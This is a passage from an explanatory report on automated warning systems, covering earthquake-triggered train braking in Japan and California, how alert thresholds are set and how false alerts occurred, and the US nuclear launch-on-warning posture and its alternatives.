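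The Fukushima accident tested the guides under much stronger shaking. Of the 62 axles with guides, 8 stayed on the rails, 47 derailed but stayed within the guides' limits, and 7 ended up beyond those limits. The other six axles, which had shorter arms holding equipment such as obstacle deflectors, all derailed, and three went beyond the rail. The train's leading axle was one of these six, and it has no car in front to hold it in line. JR East and the Hokkaido railway company, which owned part of the train, responded with a longer arm that reaches as far down as the guides.

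Good brakes are little help to a train if the viaduct beneath it collapses. Railway companies strengthened many viaducts in an emergency programme after the Kobe earthquake, and those viaducts suffered no damage in the 2011 earthquake, according to *新幹線脱線対策の進捗状況*, a progress report from Japan's transport ministry. JR East's *福島県沖地震に関する対策の方向性について* (2023) reports that reinforced columns were also undamaged in the 2022 earthquake, while some columns still awaiting reinforcement failed and let the girders above them sink.

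A viaduct can also survive an earthquake and shake a train off its rails. The Sendai viaduct was undamaged, but it naturally swayed about 1.8 times a second, so it amplified shaking close to that rate. The track moved sideways nearly 140 mm around the time of the derailment. Reinforcing a viaduct against collapse doesn't necessarily solve this problem, and the Japan Transport Safety Board recommended separate research on it.

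The three measures worked together, so their individual contributions are hard to separate precisely. At Sendai, braking removed nearly all the train's speed, so the guide contributed little. At Fukushima, braking was complete before the main shock, and the guides alone then held most of the derailed axles close to the track.

The Fukushima train also shows that a stopped train may still need people to make it safe. The shaking made a relay misfire, and several doors opened by themselves while the train was on a viaduct at night. Crew members checked that nobody had fallen out, guarded the doorways and, with help from a JR East driver travelling as a passenger, moved people out of a badly tilted car. The first passengers left the train at 03:35, about four hours after the derailment. A driverless train has no crew on board to do this work. *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit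 due to Great Earthquake* (Ishida and Ogawa, 2024) discusses this problem after an earthquake derailed a driverless train in Japan.

### BART and Metrolink

BART's top speed of 70 mph (113 km/h) is much lower than a Shinkansen's, so its trains can lose much of their speed quickly. Steady braking from 70 mph to 27 mph in 20 seconds removes 2.15 mph each second. With 11 seconds of warning, as at 60 km from the epicentre in the earlier example, a train would have slowed to about 46 mph when the S-wave arrived.

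The benefit is larger than the drop in speed suggests, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed:

share of energy left = (current speed / starting speed)²

At 46 mph the train has about 44 per cent of its original energy, so 11 seconds of braking removes more than half. The full slowdown to 27 mph removes 85 per cent. Braking for the 8 seconds of warning in the 2014 Napa earthquake would have removed about 43 per cent. The earthquake struck at about 3:20 in the morning, when no trains were running. The system activated as designed, but this didn't test how the railway would perform with passengers on board.

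Automatic braking also helps inside the blind zone. BART's server can still order trains to slow as soon as it registers strong shaking, which saves the seconds a controller would need to react. That can matter if the shaking is still building, as it was at Sendai, or if the track ahead is damaged. Automatic braking would help much less in a case like Niigata.

BART tests the earthquake warning system every three months while trains are carrying passengers. Its server simulates an earthquake, which triggers the system and makes trains slow down automatically, according to BART. This checks the whole chain from the server to the brakes. The test is possible only because an unnecessary slowdown does little harm, so nobody could test an irreversible action this way.

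People handle the restart. During the hold, BART's control centre checks the strength of the earthquake, any alarms and reports of damage. Drivers then set off slowly and inspect the track by eye. BART holds trains in case a larger earthquake follows. At Fukushima the main shock came about two minutes after the first earthquake, well inside a five-minute hold. BART releases trains sooner after a small earthquake, accepting some risk that a larger one will follow.

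Metrolink, the Southern California railway that began by sending messages to its crews, now also brakes some trains automatically. It connected ShakeAlert to Positive Train Control, an onboard system that can apply the brakes if the driver doesn't. Metrolink (2023) announced that automatic braking was in place on parts of all seven lines.

The response varies with the shaking forecast for each train. In April 2025, the system brought three trains on one line to a complete stop in response to a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, in San Diego County. According to Metrolink's *Safety Innovation* (2025), this was the first time it had done so. Trains on other lines received either an instruction to slow down or just a notification. A graded response like this limits the disruption that a false or exaggerated alarm causes for trains far from the source, but it requires a good forecast of the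 shaking at each place.

Metrolink's automatic braking also works only on Metrolink's own tracks. During a statewide earthquake drill, trains on those tracks slowed automatically to 20 mph or less for several minutes and then returned to normal operation. Crews on tracks belonging to BNSF, Union Pacific and the North County Transit District received only a notification, according to METRO Magazine's *Metrolink Uses Earthquake Safety Technology for Great California ShakeOut*. A train that leaves Metrolink's tracks can therefore lose its automatic protection, and its driver then has to read the notification and brake by hand.

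## Setting the trigger and living with false earthquake alerts

Whoever sets the trigger for an automatic brake or a phone alert has to decide how likely the danger must be before the machine acts. That threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with how much a timely response prevents.

### The threshold rule

The rule used earlier to weigh reversible actions also sets the trigger. If acting on a true alarm saves *B* and acting on a false one costs *F*, acting pays on average when the probability *p* that the danger is real satisfies

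*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*)

For a person who drops under a desk, a false alarm might do a thousandth of the harm that a true one prevents. Taking cover is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so it makes sense even if hundreds of alarms turn out false for each real one. A factory might have the opposite ratio if an emergency stop ruined its furnace and, in a real earthquake, saved only a few cheap parts. If a false alarm cost the factory a thousand times what a true one saved, the threshold would be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. Sensors can rarely give that much certainty within seconds, so the factory shouldn't automate the stop.

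*B* and *F* differ from user to user, so people who receive the same warning should set different triggers. They also have to translate the rule into something a sensor can measure. For example, if damaging shaking at a site has followed 2 per cent of forecasts of intensity 4 and 40 per cent of forecasts of intensity 6, a person with a threshold of 0.1 per cent should act on both. A factory that loses a quarter as much in a false stop as it saves in a timely one has a threshold of 20 per cent, so it should stop only for the forecast of 6.

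Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because a later response usually saves less. Suppose an alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real, *B* is 100 and *F* is 1. Acting at once gains about 4 units on average (0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1). If waiting would reveal whether the alarm is real but halve *B*, it would gain only 2.5 units on average, so acting at once is better. If *F* is 10 instead, acting at once loses 4.5 units on average, and waiting is better.

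### Why phones and trains use different triggers

The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* lists the settings for phones. The MyShake app sends an alert if the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5 and the forecast shaking is at least intensity 3 (weak). Wireless Emergency Alerts require magnitude 5.0 and intensity 4. BART slows its trains only if the forecast is above intensity 4. Taking cover interrupts a person for a few seconds, while a slowdown delays a whole railway, so BART has reason to wait for a stronger forecast. Wireless alerts also reach people who never asked for them, which may justify a higher threshold than for an app people choose to install.

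MyShake's low threshold causes many unnecessary alerts. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County triggered alerts to well over a million people, according to Robert de Groot of the USGS (ABC7 News, *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*, 2026), but most people in the Bay Area felt no shaking. The first magnitude estimate was also too high, which extended the alerts to Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away (Palma, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, 2026).

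Japan sets different alert triggers by how many stations have detected an earthquake, rather than by how strong the shaking is. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which issues the country's earthquake alerts, publishes a "forecast" even when only one station has detected an earthquake, but a public "warning" needs at least two. Factories use the forecasts to control machines quickly. The agency's guidelines advise against using single-station forecasts to alert people, but operators may use them to control equipment where speed matters most, provided they accept the risk.

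A factory operator knows what a needless stop costs and bears that cost. A false alert of a huge earthquake in a large city can cause panic and weaken trust in the next alert, so its *F* is much larger than that of an alert that only sends people under a desk for a few seconds. These differences explain the apparent reversal of the Californian arrangement, in which phones respond to weaker forecasts than trains do.

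### The false alert of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 in the morning on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert published a message about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. There had been no earthquake. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) gives the shaking that the system forecast for four cities. Applying the Californian triggers to that forecast shows how differently users of one false message can fare:

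| City | Forecast intensity | Forecast warning | MyShake (3 or more) | Wireless alert (4 or more) | BART's trigger (above 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson City | 5 | 7 s | alert | alert | slow trains |
| Reno | 4 | 12 s | alert | alert | no action |
| South Lake Tahoe | 4 | 15 s | alert | alert | no action |
| Sacramento | 3 | none given | alert | no alert | no action |

Phones as far away as San Francisco sounded the alarm. San Francisco is farther from the supposed epicentre than Sacramento, so the forecast there should have been no higher than 3, and BART's trigger would not have slowed its trains. USGS's 13 January statement, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), mentions no deliveries except to phones.

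In that statement, the USGS traces the false alert to five seismometers near the California–Nevada border. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres, and a fourth was broken. The fifth, at an urban station, picked up local noise, which is common at such stations but seldom strong enough to matter. The USGS concedes that the software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

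Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reports that earlier findings pointed to a faulty power system at one Nevada station, which disrupted data transmission. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps operate ShakeAlert, told Graff that the alert system should have discarded the bad data.

ShakeAlert publishes messages without human approval, so people could only correct the mistake afterwards. Staff who watch the system around the clock checked the data and removed the earthquake from the website, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). Press accounts say they did this within moments. The USGS announced the cancellation on X at 8:45, about 38 minutes after the first message, according to SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025). By then, at least one television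 station had covered the earthquake, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. Even a cancellation within a minute would have come too late to stop people taking cover, because the forecast gave them at most 15 seconds.

Five Democratic members of the House of Representatives from California wrote to the USGS on 10 December to ask why several stations had reported shaking and what checks the system makes before it alerts the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They also asked how the USGS was working with state and local emergency managers, and what criteria determine whether an alert goes out. The January statement answers the first question and part of the second.

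Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the false alert. In January the USGS was still working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers. In March 2026 its automated detection system listed several more earthquakes that had not happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). No phone alarms sounded, but all of these were too small to meet MyShake's magnitude threshold, so the episode doesn't show whether the safeguards against larger false earthquakes have improved.

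### Why agreement between stations failed

ShakeAlert's four-station minimum is a strong safeguard if the stations, which are about 20 km apart, fail independently. Suppose each of four stations has a one in 1,000 chance of a false trigger in a given minute. The chance that all four trigger falsely in the same minute is

(1/1,000)⁴ = one in a trillion

Now suppose three of the stations share a communications link, which corrupts the data from all three as often as a single station used to fail. A false alert then needs only a link failure and one other false trigger:

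1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million

The shared link has made a false alert a million times more likely, although the rule still requires four stations. The real figures are unknown, but in December several stations also shared a fault. A communications failure triggered three stations, a broken seismometer triggered a fourth and local noise triggered a fifth. If the software had counted the three stations affected by the communications failure as one, it would have had only three sources, one fewer than the minimum.

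Such a rule would also delay some real alerts, especially where stations are few and many share a data route. The system can also check whether neighbouring stations record no shaking when they should. This check takes up warning time too, because a P-wave travelling at 6 km/s needs more than three seconds to reach the next station 20 km away.

Discarding every suspicious reading can make estimates worse. During the December 2024 Cape Mendocino earthquake, a spurious trigger from one station happened to keep ShakeAlert's location estimate accurate, and therefore its magnitude estimate too. Lux and colleagues still list the handling of spurious triggers among the problems the earthquake exposed.

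### Japan's false and exaggerated alerts

Japan has had both false alerts and alerts that greatly exaggerated real earthquakes. Japan's intensity scale runs from 0 to 7, with 5 and 6 each divided into lower and upper, so its numbers don't match those of the Mercalli scale.

| | August 2016 | January 2018 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual event | no earthquake | earthquakes of magnitude 4.4 and 3.9 at the same time | magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the remote island of Torishima |
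| Forecast | magnitude 9.1, intensity 7 | intensity 5-upper | magnitude 7.3 |
| Highest intensity observed | none | 3 | below 1 |
| Cause | failed power unit at one station | software treated two earthquakes as one | software put the earthquake in the wrong place |

The 2016 false alert came from a single station at Futtsu, on Tokyo Bay. The Japan Meteorological Agency cancelled it after 15 seconds because neighbouring stations recorded no shaking, according to its *平成28年8月1日17時09分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016). As intended, the two-station rule prevented a public warning.

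But smartphone apps passed the single-station forecast to the public. One app, Yurekuru, warned users that a magnitude 9.1 earthquake was about to hit Tokyo, according to Khaleej Times' *False megaquake alert shakes Tokyo* (2016). Some train services in Tokyo shut down temporarily, the Macau Daily Times reported. In its review, the Japan Meteorological Agency found that some recipients never got the cancellation and that this affected railway operations. Automated response systems therefore need a reliable way to receive cancellations as well as alerts.

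The Japan Meteorological Agency decided to make its software reject shaking too large to be physically plausible and cap its magnitude estimates. Until those changes were ready, it kept 15 stations with the same type of power unit out of the system. This could delay detection of a shallow earthquake near one of them by up to about 4 seconds, according to the agency's *平成28年8月1日に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）の原因等について* (2016). An S-wave travels about 14 km in that time.

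In January 2018, two small earthquakes occurred on opposite sides of Japan, one off Ibaraki and the other in western Toyama. The software located the earthquake off Ibaraki but used the strength of shaking from the one in Toyama, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *平成30年1月5日11時02分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2018). Because shaking fades with distance, strong readings so far from the supposed source implied a much larger earthquake. Millions of people in and around Tokyo received a loud alert on their phones, according to AFP's *Two minor quakes 'wrongly trigger' Japan's alert system* (2018).

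The agency had already changed its software in December 2016 to prevent this kind of error, adding a method for telling simultaneous earthquakes apart. Simultaneous aftershocks had caused more than 40 false alarms in the two months after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. The 2018 alert was the new method's first inappropriate warning, according to *How to improve earthquake early warning for multiple simultaneous earthquakes*.

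It was also an outlier that year. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *平成30年（2018年）の緊急地震速報の提供状況* compares the forecast intensity with the highest observed intensity for each public warning. The two differed by three steps on the scale in January, but by no more than one in each of the 12 warnings that followed, up to early October.

The July 2020 warning covered Tokyo and 14 prefectures, but no station recorded shaking of even intensity 1. The software had placed the earthquake south of the Boso Peninsula, near Tokyo, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和２年７月30日９時38分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2020). Its magnitude estimate of 7.3 corresponded to a seismic moment almost 180 times that of the real earthquake.

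Requiring two stations couldn't prevent the errors of 2018 and 2020, because real waves had reached the stations and the software misinterpreted them. Software that processes every station's data is shared, like a communications link, so adding stations doesn't make its errors independent.

### How well the public tolerates false alerts

*F* should include any loss of trust. Suppose the harm from a needless dash for cover equals a thousandth of *B*, but each false alert also leads one person in a hundred to ignore the next real warning. That adds a hundredth of *B* to *F* on average and raises the threshold from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If one person in ten ignored the next warning, the threshold would be about 9 per cent. The right trigger for phones therefore depends heavily on how people behave after a false alert.

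What people regard as false also matters. ShakeAlert had sent more than 170 correct alerts since 2019 before it sent its first false one, according to *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada* (Phan, 2025). By that count, fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts were false. But an alert counts as correct if there was an earthquake, even if many recipients felt nothing. The count also leaves out other failures that users may remember. In 2021 phones across Northern California warned of a magnitude 6 earthquake near Truckee that was really a 4.7, and in 2023 a time-zone error caused a drill meant for 10:19 a.m. to wake MyShake users at 3:19 a.m. (Lin, *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada*).

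Some seismologists think people should accept many unnecessary alerts. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Palma she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. De Groot regards unnecessary alerts as a good way to practice for a major earthquake. Both work with earthquakes professionally, so they may tolerate unnecessary alerts better than the public does.

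The number of people who use the alerts is only weak evidence of trust. Early data showed that at least 657,000 people received the June 2026 alert through MyShake, six months after the false one. Many people evidently still had the app or had installed it since, but the figure doesn't show how many took cover. The app's total of more than four million downloads doesn't show this either, and it doesn't fall when someone deletes the app.

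A better test would compare people who received the December alert with similar people who didn't, and measure how many in each group took cover at the next real warning. It would have to include people who had since deleted the app or silenced its alerts, because a survey of current users alone would miss those whose trust had fallen the most.

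## Launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack

A missile in a fixed silo is easy to find and can't move. An adversary that aims enough accurate warheads at it may destroy it before anyone orders its use. A state can avoid that loss by firing its silo missiles while the attacking ones are still in flight, but it then commits itself to nuclear war based on sensor readings that are only minutes old.

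In the 1970s, US planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos and the centres that commanded them. In response, the government required in 1979 that Minuteman missiles be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). In the 1980s it extended the posture to missiles on submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service, the purpose was to give the president the option to launch before most of the attacking warheads exploded on US soil.

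"Launch on warning" and "launch under attack" often mean the same thing. Some writers use the first term for a launch based on sensor reports alone and the second for a launch after stronger confirmation, such as a nuclear explosion. US officials prefer "launch under attack", which suggests that the attack is known to be real. However, Falcone and colleagues describe a procedure in which sensor data showing "medium or high confidence" of a threat is enough to convene the president and advisers. The president may then order a launch before anyone is certain that the warning is real.

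### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

Satellites pick up a launch after about a minute and send their data to ground stations, the main one at Buckley in Colorado. The 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses divides the work that follows into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or the sun's glare. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens the United States or its interests, and notification means sending the result to the command centres. Crews at Buckley get regular practice, because even on a quiet shift they see roughly 6 to 20 missile launches around the world.

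Radars then look for the same missiles. The instruction lists radar sites in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and the United Kingdom. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, judges whether North America is under attack. If the responsible command can't make its assessment, Strategic Command makes it instead.

An emergency conference call connects the president with senior advisers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, officers then brief the president on the options and their consequences, verify that the decision comes from the president, put the order into the required format and send it to the launch crews. Falcone and colleagues estimate that the launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 minutes for everything else.

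If radar confirmation arrives ten minutes after launch, as on Blair's timeline, 15 of those 25 minutes remain. The two to three minutes that Lewis leaves the president, in his timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, imply that assessing the attack, reaching the president, giving the briefing and sending the order take 12 or 13 minutes. Blair's estimate of seven minutes implies about eight for the same steps:

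30 − (10 + 8 + 5) = 7 minutes

On these assumptions, the two estimates differ in how fast people can assess the warning, make the telephone calls and brief the president, not in the speed of missiles or sensors. Some steps can also overlap. If the conference starts on satellite data alone, the president gains several minutes but hears the first part of the briefing before radar has confirmed the attack.

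The president is likely to have had less practice than anyone else on the call. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, expects any president to lack a deep understanding of the system. After observing many exercises, he thinks a president would very probably be uncertain in the vital minutes. Advisers may be hard to find, and the attacker's intentions may become clear only gradually, if at all.

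### An attack from a nearby submarine

A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast can arrive in roughly 10 to 15 minutes. Take 12 minutes as an example, and suppose that officials act on the satellite's report after one minute without waiting for radar. With Blair's implied eight minutes for the human steps and five for the launch, the result is

12 − (1 + 8 + 5) = −2 minutes

The president would have no time to think, and the order would still come too late.

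Such an attack would probably threaten Washington before it threatened the silos, which are far inland in states such as Montana and North Dakota. The person authorized to order the missiles' use could be dead while many of them were still intact. Winnefeld thinks it would then be very difficult to get a usable order from a successor. The deadline in this case comes from the vulnerability of the president and the communications network, so stronger silos would not extend it.

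### What is automatic, what is prepared and what people decide

Machines do most of the sensing and processing, but under US procedures, people judge whether an attack is under way and decide whether to respond.

| Step | Machines | Prepared in advance | People at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars sense missiles; computers combine the reports | Rules for classifying launches | Crews check and report what the sensors show |
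| Assessment | Computers supply tracks and other attack data | Reporting procedures and backup sites | The NORAD commander judges whether the attack is real |
| Decision | Communications links carry the conference | Strike options, legal review and identification codes | The president chooses an option or declines to launch |
| Launch | Networks carry the order; missiles fly to their targets | Message formats and crew procedures | Officers send the order and crews carry it out |

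Warning messages travel over a fast link and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so the same report can arrive twice. According to Hayes, software deletes the second copy so the centre doesn't process it again. If the data lines or the main computers fail, sensor crews can pass on their reports by voice in a set format.

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) confirms that the country aims its missiles at the open ocean on ordinary days, so a missile launched by accident should fall into the sea. Crews therefore need target data as well as permission to carry out a strike.

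The same report commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Including "informing" matters because a president can only be as well informed as the people who assess the warning. In 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed that only humans should decide on nuclear use, according to *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* by Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment.

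Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee an independent check. Falcone and colleagues imagine a warning-centre sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to report an incoming missile and can no longer see the raw data, because new software shows only its conclusion. The reasoning behind this scenario is sound. Real attacks are so rare that the software would correctly report "no attack" almost every time, and crews could come to trust it more than they should. The software would also have to learn from simulations based on intelligence about foreign missiles, so it might misjudge a new type. Dumbacher thinks most current upgrades to US nuclear systems replace analogue equipment with digital and don't necessarily add machine learning, but she names early warning as a likely exception.

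### Having the option and relying on it

A state has the option to launch on warning if its sensors, communications and missiles are fast enough. It relies on that option if it couldn't retaliate adequately after absorbing the attack. In the 2024 report, the US Department of Defense says the United States can launch during a nuclear attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". The department also has instructions to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack. US silo missiles nevertheless stay on alert every day, and part of the US submarine force is always at sea.

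Falcone and colleagues argue that having the option to launch on warning creates pressure even if the country does not need it. A president who receives a warning must decide before the missiles land whether to launch, and letting the time run out is also a choice with political and military consequences. The president faces this deadline even if the country's declared policy is sincere.

According to *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024), the 2024 report summarizes classified guidance that Biden reportedly issued that April. Current policy may change. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 gives few details about nuclear weapons (Atlantic Council, *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START*), and the Pentagon has been conducting a separate nuclear strategy review. According to the Arms Control Association's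 *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as many of an adversary's nuclear weapons as possible. He also wants more options for regional nuclear war. Neither change would by itself remove the option to launch under attack.

### Russia and China

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched against Russia or its allies. This permits a launch before impact but doesn't require one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the nuclear codes. Outsiders don't know whether a launch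 needs all three, although Russia designed the system to prevent one person from ordering it alone.

China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but its forces are changing in ways that would make a launch on warning easier. In *Launch on warning*, Gorgoń (2026) argues that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads is. He describes an "early warning counterstrike" that combines satellites, radars and forces on alert.

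A draft Pentagon report estimated that China had probably placed more than 100 solid-fuel missiles in its three newest silo fields, according to a Reuters report relayed in Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*. These missiles need no fuelling before launch, so crews can fire them quickly. China rejects such reports as attempts to smear it. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates China's total stockpile at about 600 warheads.

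More silos give China a version of the problem the United States faced in the 1970s. Launching on warning is compatible with China's no-first-use promise only if the warning is correct and the other side has already fired. If the warning were false, China would break its promise without realizing it.

### The case for the posture

Supporters of launching on warning argue that it protects the silo force by deterring attacks on it, since an adversary who expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive has little reason to fire at them. The option could therefore succeed without any president ever using it, but it requires working sensors and a credible ability to respond in time.

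The option also lets a president use the whole force if there is strong evidence of a huge attack, or wait if there is doubt. Winnefeld wants to keep immediate launch for cases where an attack is certain, even though he considers the present system dangerous. Silo missiles respond faster than submarines or bombers and would still be available if a technical fault disabled another type of missile or warhead.

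How much launching on warning protects depends on how many silo missiles would survive without it. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would then be empty. If those results are right, the main reason for launching early has weakened. The results depend on assumptions about the accuracy, reliability and number of the attacking warheads, and could change if an attacker improved its forces.

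### The case against it

Launching on warning doesn't stop the warheads already in flight. If the attack is real, the military benefit is limited to what the missiles saved from destruction can do that the surviving forces couldn't. If the warning is false, the launch starts a nuclear war. The threshold rule for earthquake alerts would therefore require near certainty before a launch, but the sensors have only minutes to provide the evidence. Warning systems produced serious false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

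Warning systems are vulnerable to deliberate deception as well as technical error. Falcone and colleagues consider two kinds of attack, in which hackers either hide real missiles from a warning system or insert false ones. They think a major nuclear power would be more likely to hide its missiles, to shorten the president's decision time. A weaker state or a terrorist group might fake an attack in the hope of provoking a war between others. Adding a second type of sensor protects against such deception only if the attackers can't deceive both types.

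Each side's posture also affects how long the other has to decide. The Arms Control Association argues that US plans to destroy Russian and Chinese weapons before launch give both countries a reason to fire sooner in a crisis. The United States has the same incentive when an adversary threatens its silos. If both sides shorten their procedures to protect vulnerable missiles, each has less time to find out that a warning is false.

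### Riding out the attack

The simplest alternative is to wait until the attack has landed and retaliate with whatever survives. Dumbacher points out that current US policy already allows a president to do this. Waiting would provide much stronger evidence than the sensors' prediction, because US satellites also carry instruments that detect nuclear explosions. If nothing exploded, it would be clear that the alarm was false.

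If the country rode out an attack, it could also lose most of its silo missiles and its president. Retaliation would then require surviving commanders as well as surviving weapons, and would depend on communications and lines of succession that had just been under nuclear attack. The Strategic Command instruction addresses some of this by requiring certain warning systems to keep working through every phase of a war, though more slowly and less accurately. But an adversary that believed it could destroy the command system might doubt that retaliation would follow, which would weaken deterrence.

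### Deciding under attack

Winnefeld proposes a compromise called "decide under attack". During the warning, the president would order retaliation to begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that had taken off immediately and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. The president would cancel the order if nothing exploded, but the forces would still follow it if a real attack killed the president.

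| President's choice | Attack is real | Warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Immediate retaliation | Nuclear war by mistake |
| Do nothing | Possible failure to retaliate | A close call |
| Order a delayed launch | Retaliation follows even if the president dies | The president cancels the order |

Missiles normally launch only if the president orders it, but after a delayed order they launch unless the order is cancelled, so safety depends on the cancellation getting through. Winnefeld accepts that risk because he considers a disaster extremely unlikely. It would require a false warning, a presidential order and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the president's incapacity with no successor at hand.

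That is persuasive if the failures are independent, but one attacker could cause several of them. Falcone and colleagues, who support the proposal, identify this as its potential weak point. A hacker could fake a convincing attack across several systems, then disrupt the communications needed to cancel the response. Falcone and colleagues reply that the delay gives officials time to find other ways to communicate, since a false attack would leave the rest of the country's networks working. This makes an accidental war less likely but doesn't rule it out.

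Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt Winnefeld's proposal because of problems with deterrence and with reassuring allies. An adversary might see the delay as an opportunity to destroy more of the US force or to bargain before retaliation began. The proposal also does little to save the silo missiles, which would have to survive the attack to be used in retaliation. It would help most if the submarines could already retaliate adequately on their own.

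Some people argue that bombers already provide a delayed response, since their crews can turn back. Winnefeld answers that bombers make up only a small part of the force and are rarely on alert. Their survival and communications aren't certain either.

### Relying on submarines or retiring the silos

Submarines at sea are hard to find, so a state can wait to use their missiles. If the United States relied on submarines for retaliation, it could keep its silo missiles without needing new weapons, but the president and planners would have to accept losing the silo missiles in an attack. The objection is that one technical fault could affect a whole class of missile or warhead, and better detection methods could expose the submarines. The Department of Defense keeps nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air partly to guard against such failures.

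Retiring the silo missiles would go further, because a president would no longer have to choose between launching them and losing them. Supporters of silos reply that an attacker currently has to use hundreds of warheads against them, deep inside US territory. Without silos, they say, it could concentrate on far fewer targets, such as submarine ports, bomber bases and command centres. Winnefeld's argument about redundancy applies more strongly to retiring the missiles than to a policy that merely stops depending on them.

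Retiring the silos also wouldn't remove all the time pressure. The president and the communications network would remain vulnerable, particularly to a submarine attack, so some advisers might still urge an immediate order. Each of these reforms would require a way for someone to give valid orders after an attack on Washington.

### Requiring a second person's consent

US presidents have had sole authority to order nuclear use since 1948. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with that arrangement. Sole authority also makes one person a possible point of failure. After an assassination attempt in 1981, President Reagan was separated from his military aide, and the FBI later recovered his codes from a hospital bin.

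A second official whose consent was required could catch an irrational or mistaken order, but would also have to be reachable in time. If the president and the second official each had a 90 per cent chance of being reachable, and the two chances were independent, both would be reachable only 81 per cent of the time. The second official would also need a briefing, and might have no better information than the president. In a conference that allows two or three minutes for the decision, the second official's consent could easily become a formality.

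Many proposals avoid the delay by exempting retaliation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a bill proposed in 2017 would have required Congress to declare war before a president could use nuclear weapons first, but would have let the president alone decide how to respond to an attack. *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* describes similar proposals to involve Congress or other officials. Supporters of these proposals claim the president would remain free to respond to an attack. Such a rule could restrain a president who wanted to start a war, but it couldn't prevent a launch on a false warning, because everyone on the call would believe they were retaliating.

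## How nuclear false alarms were recognised in time

To prevent a launch on a false warning, somebody has to recognise the error before the president must decide. People have done this several times since 1979, usually within minutes. They relied on different clues, some of which would be weaker in a crisis.

### Thousands of alarms and four serious ones

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system after a run of false alarms in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers begin with a missile display conference. If they can't rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts precautions to protect the forces. A missile attack conference adds the president.

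| Type of conference | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

The routine conferences averaged about 4 a day in 1979 and 12 a day in the first half of 1980. They dealt with real sensor detections, such as heat resembling a missile's exhaust, and with changes to the sensors themselves. NORAD told the senators that equipment faults also produced false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of these incidents before June 1980.

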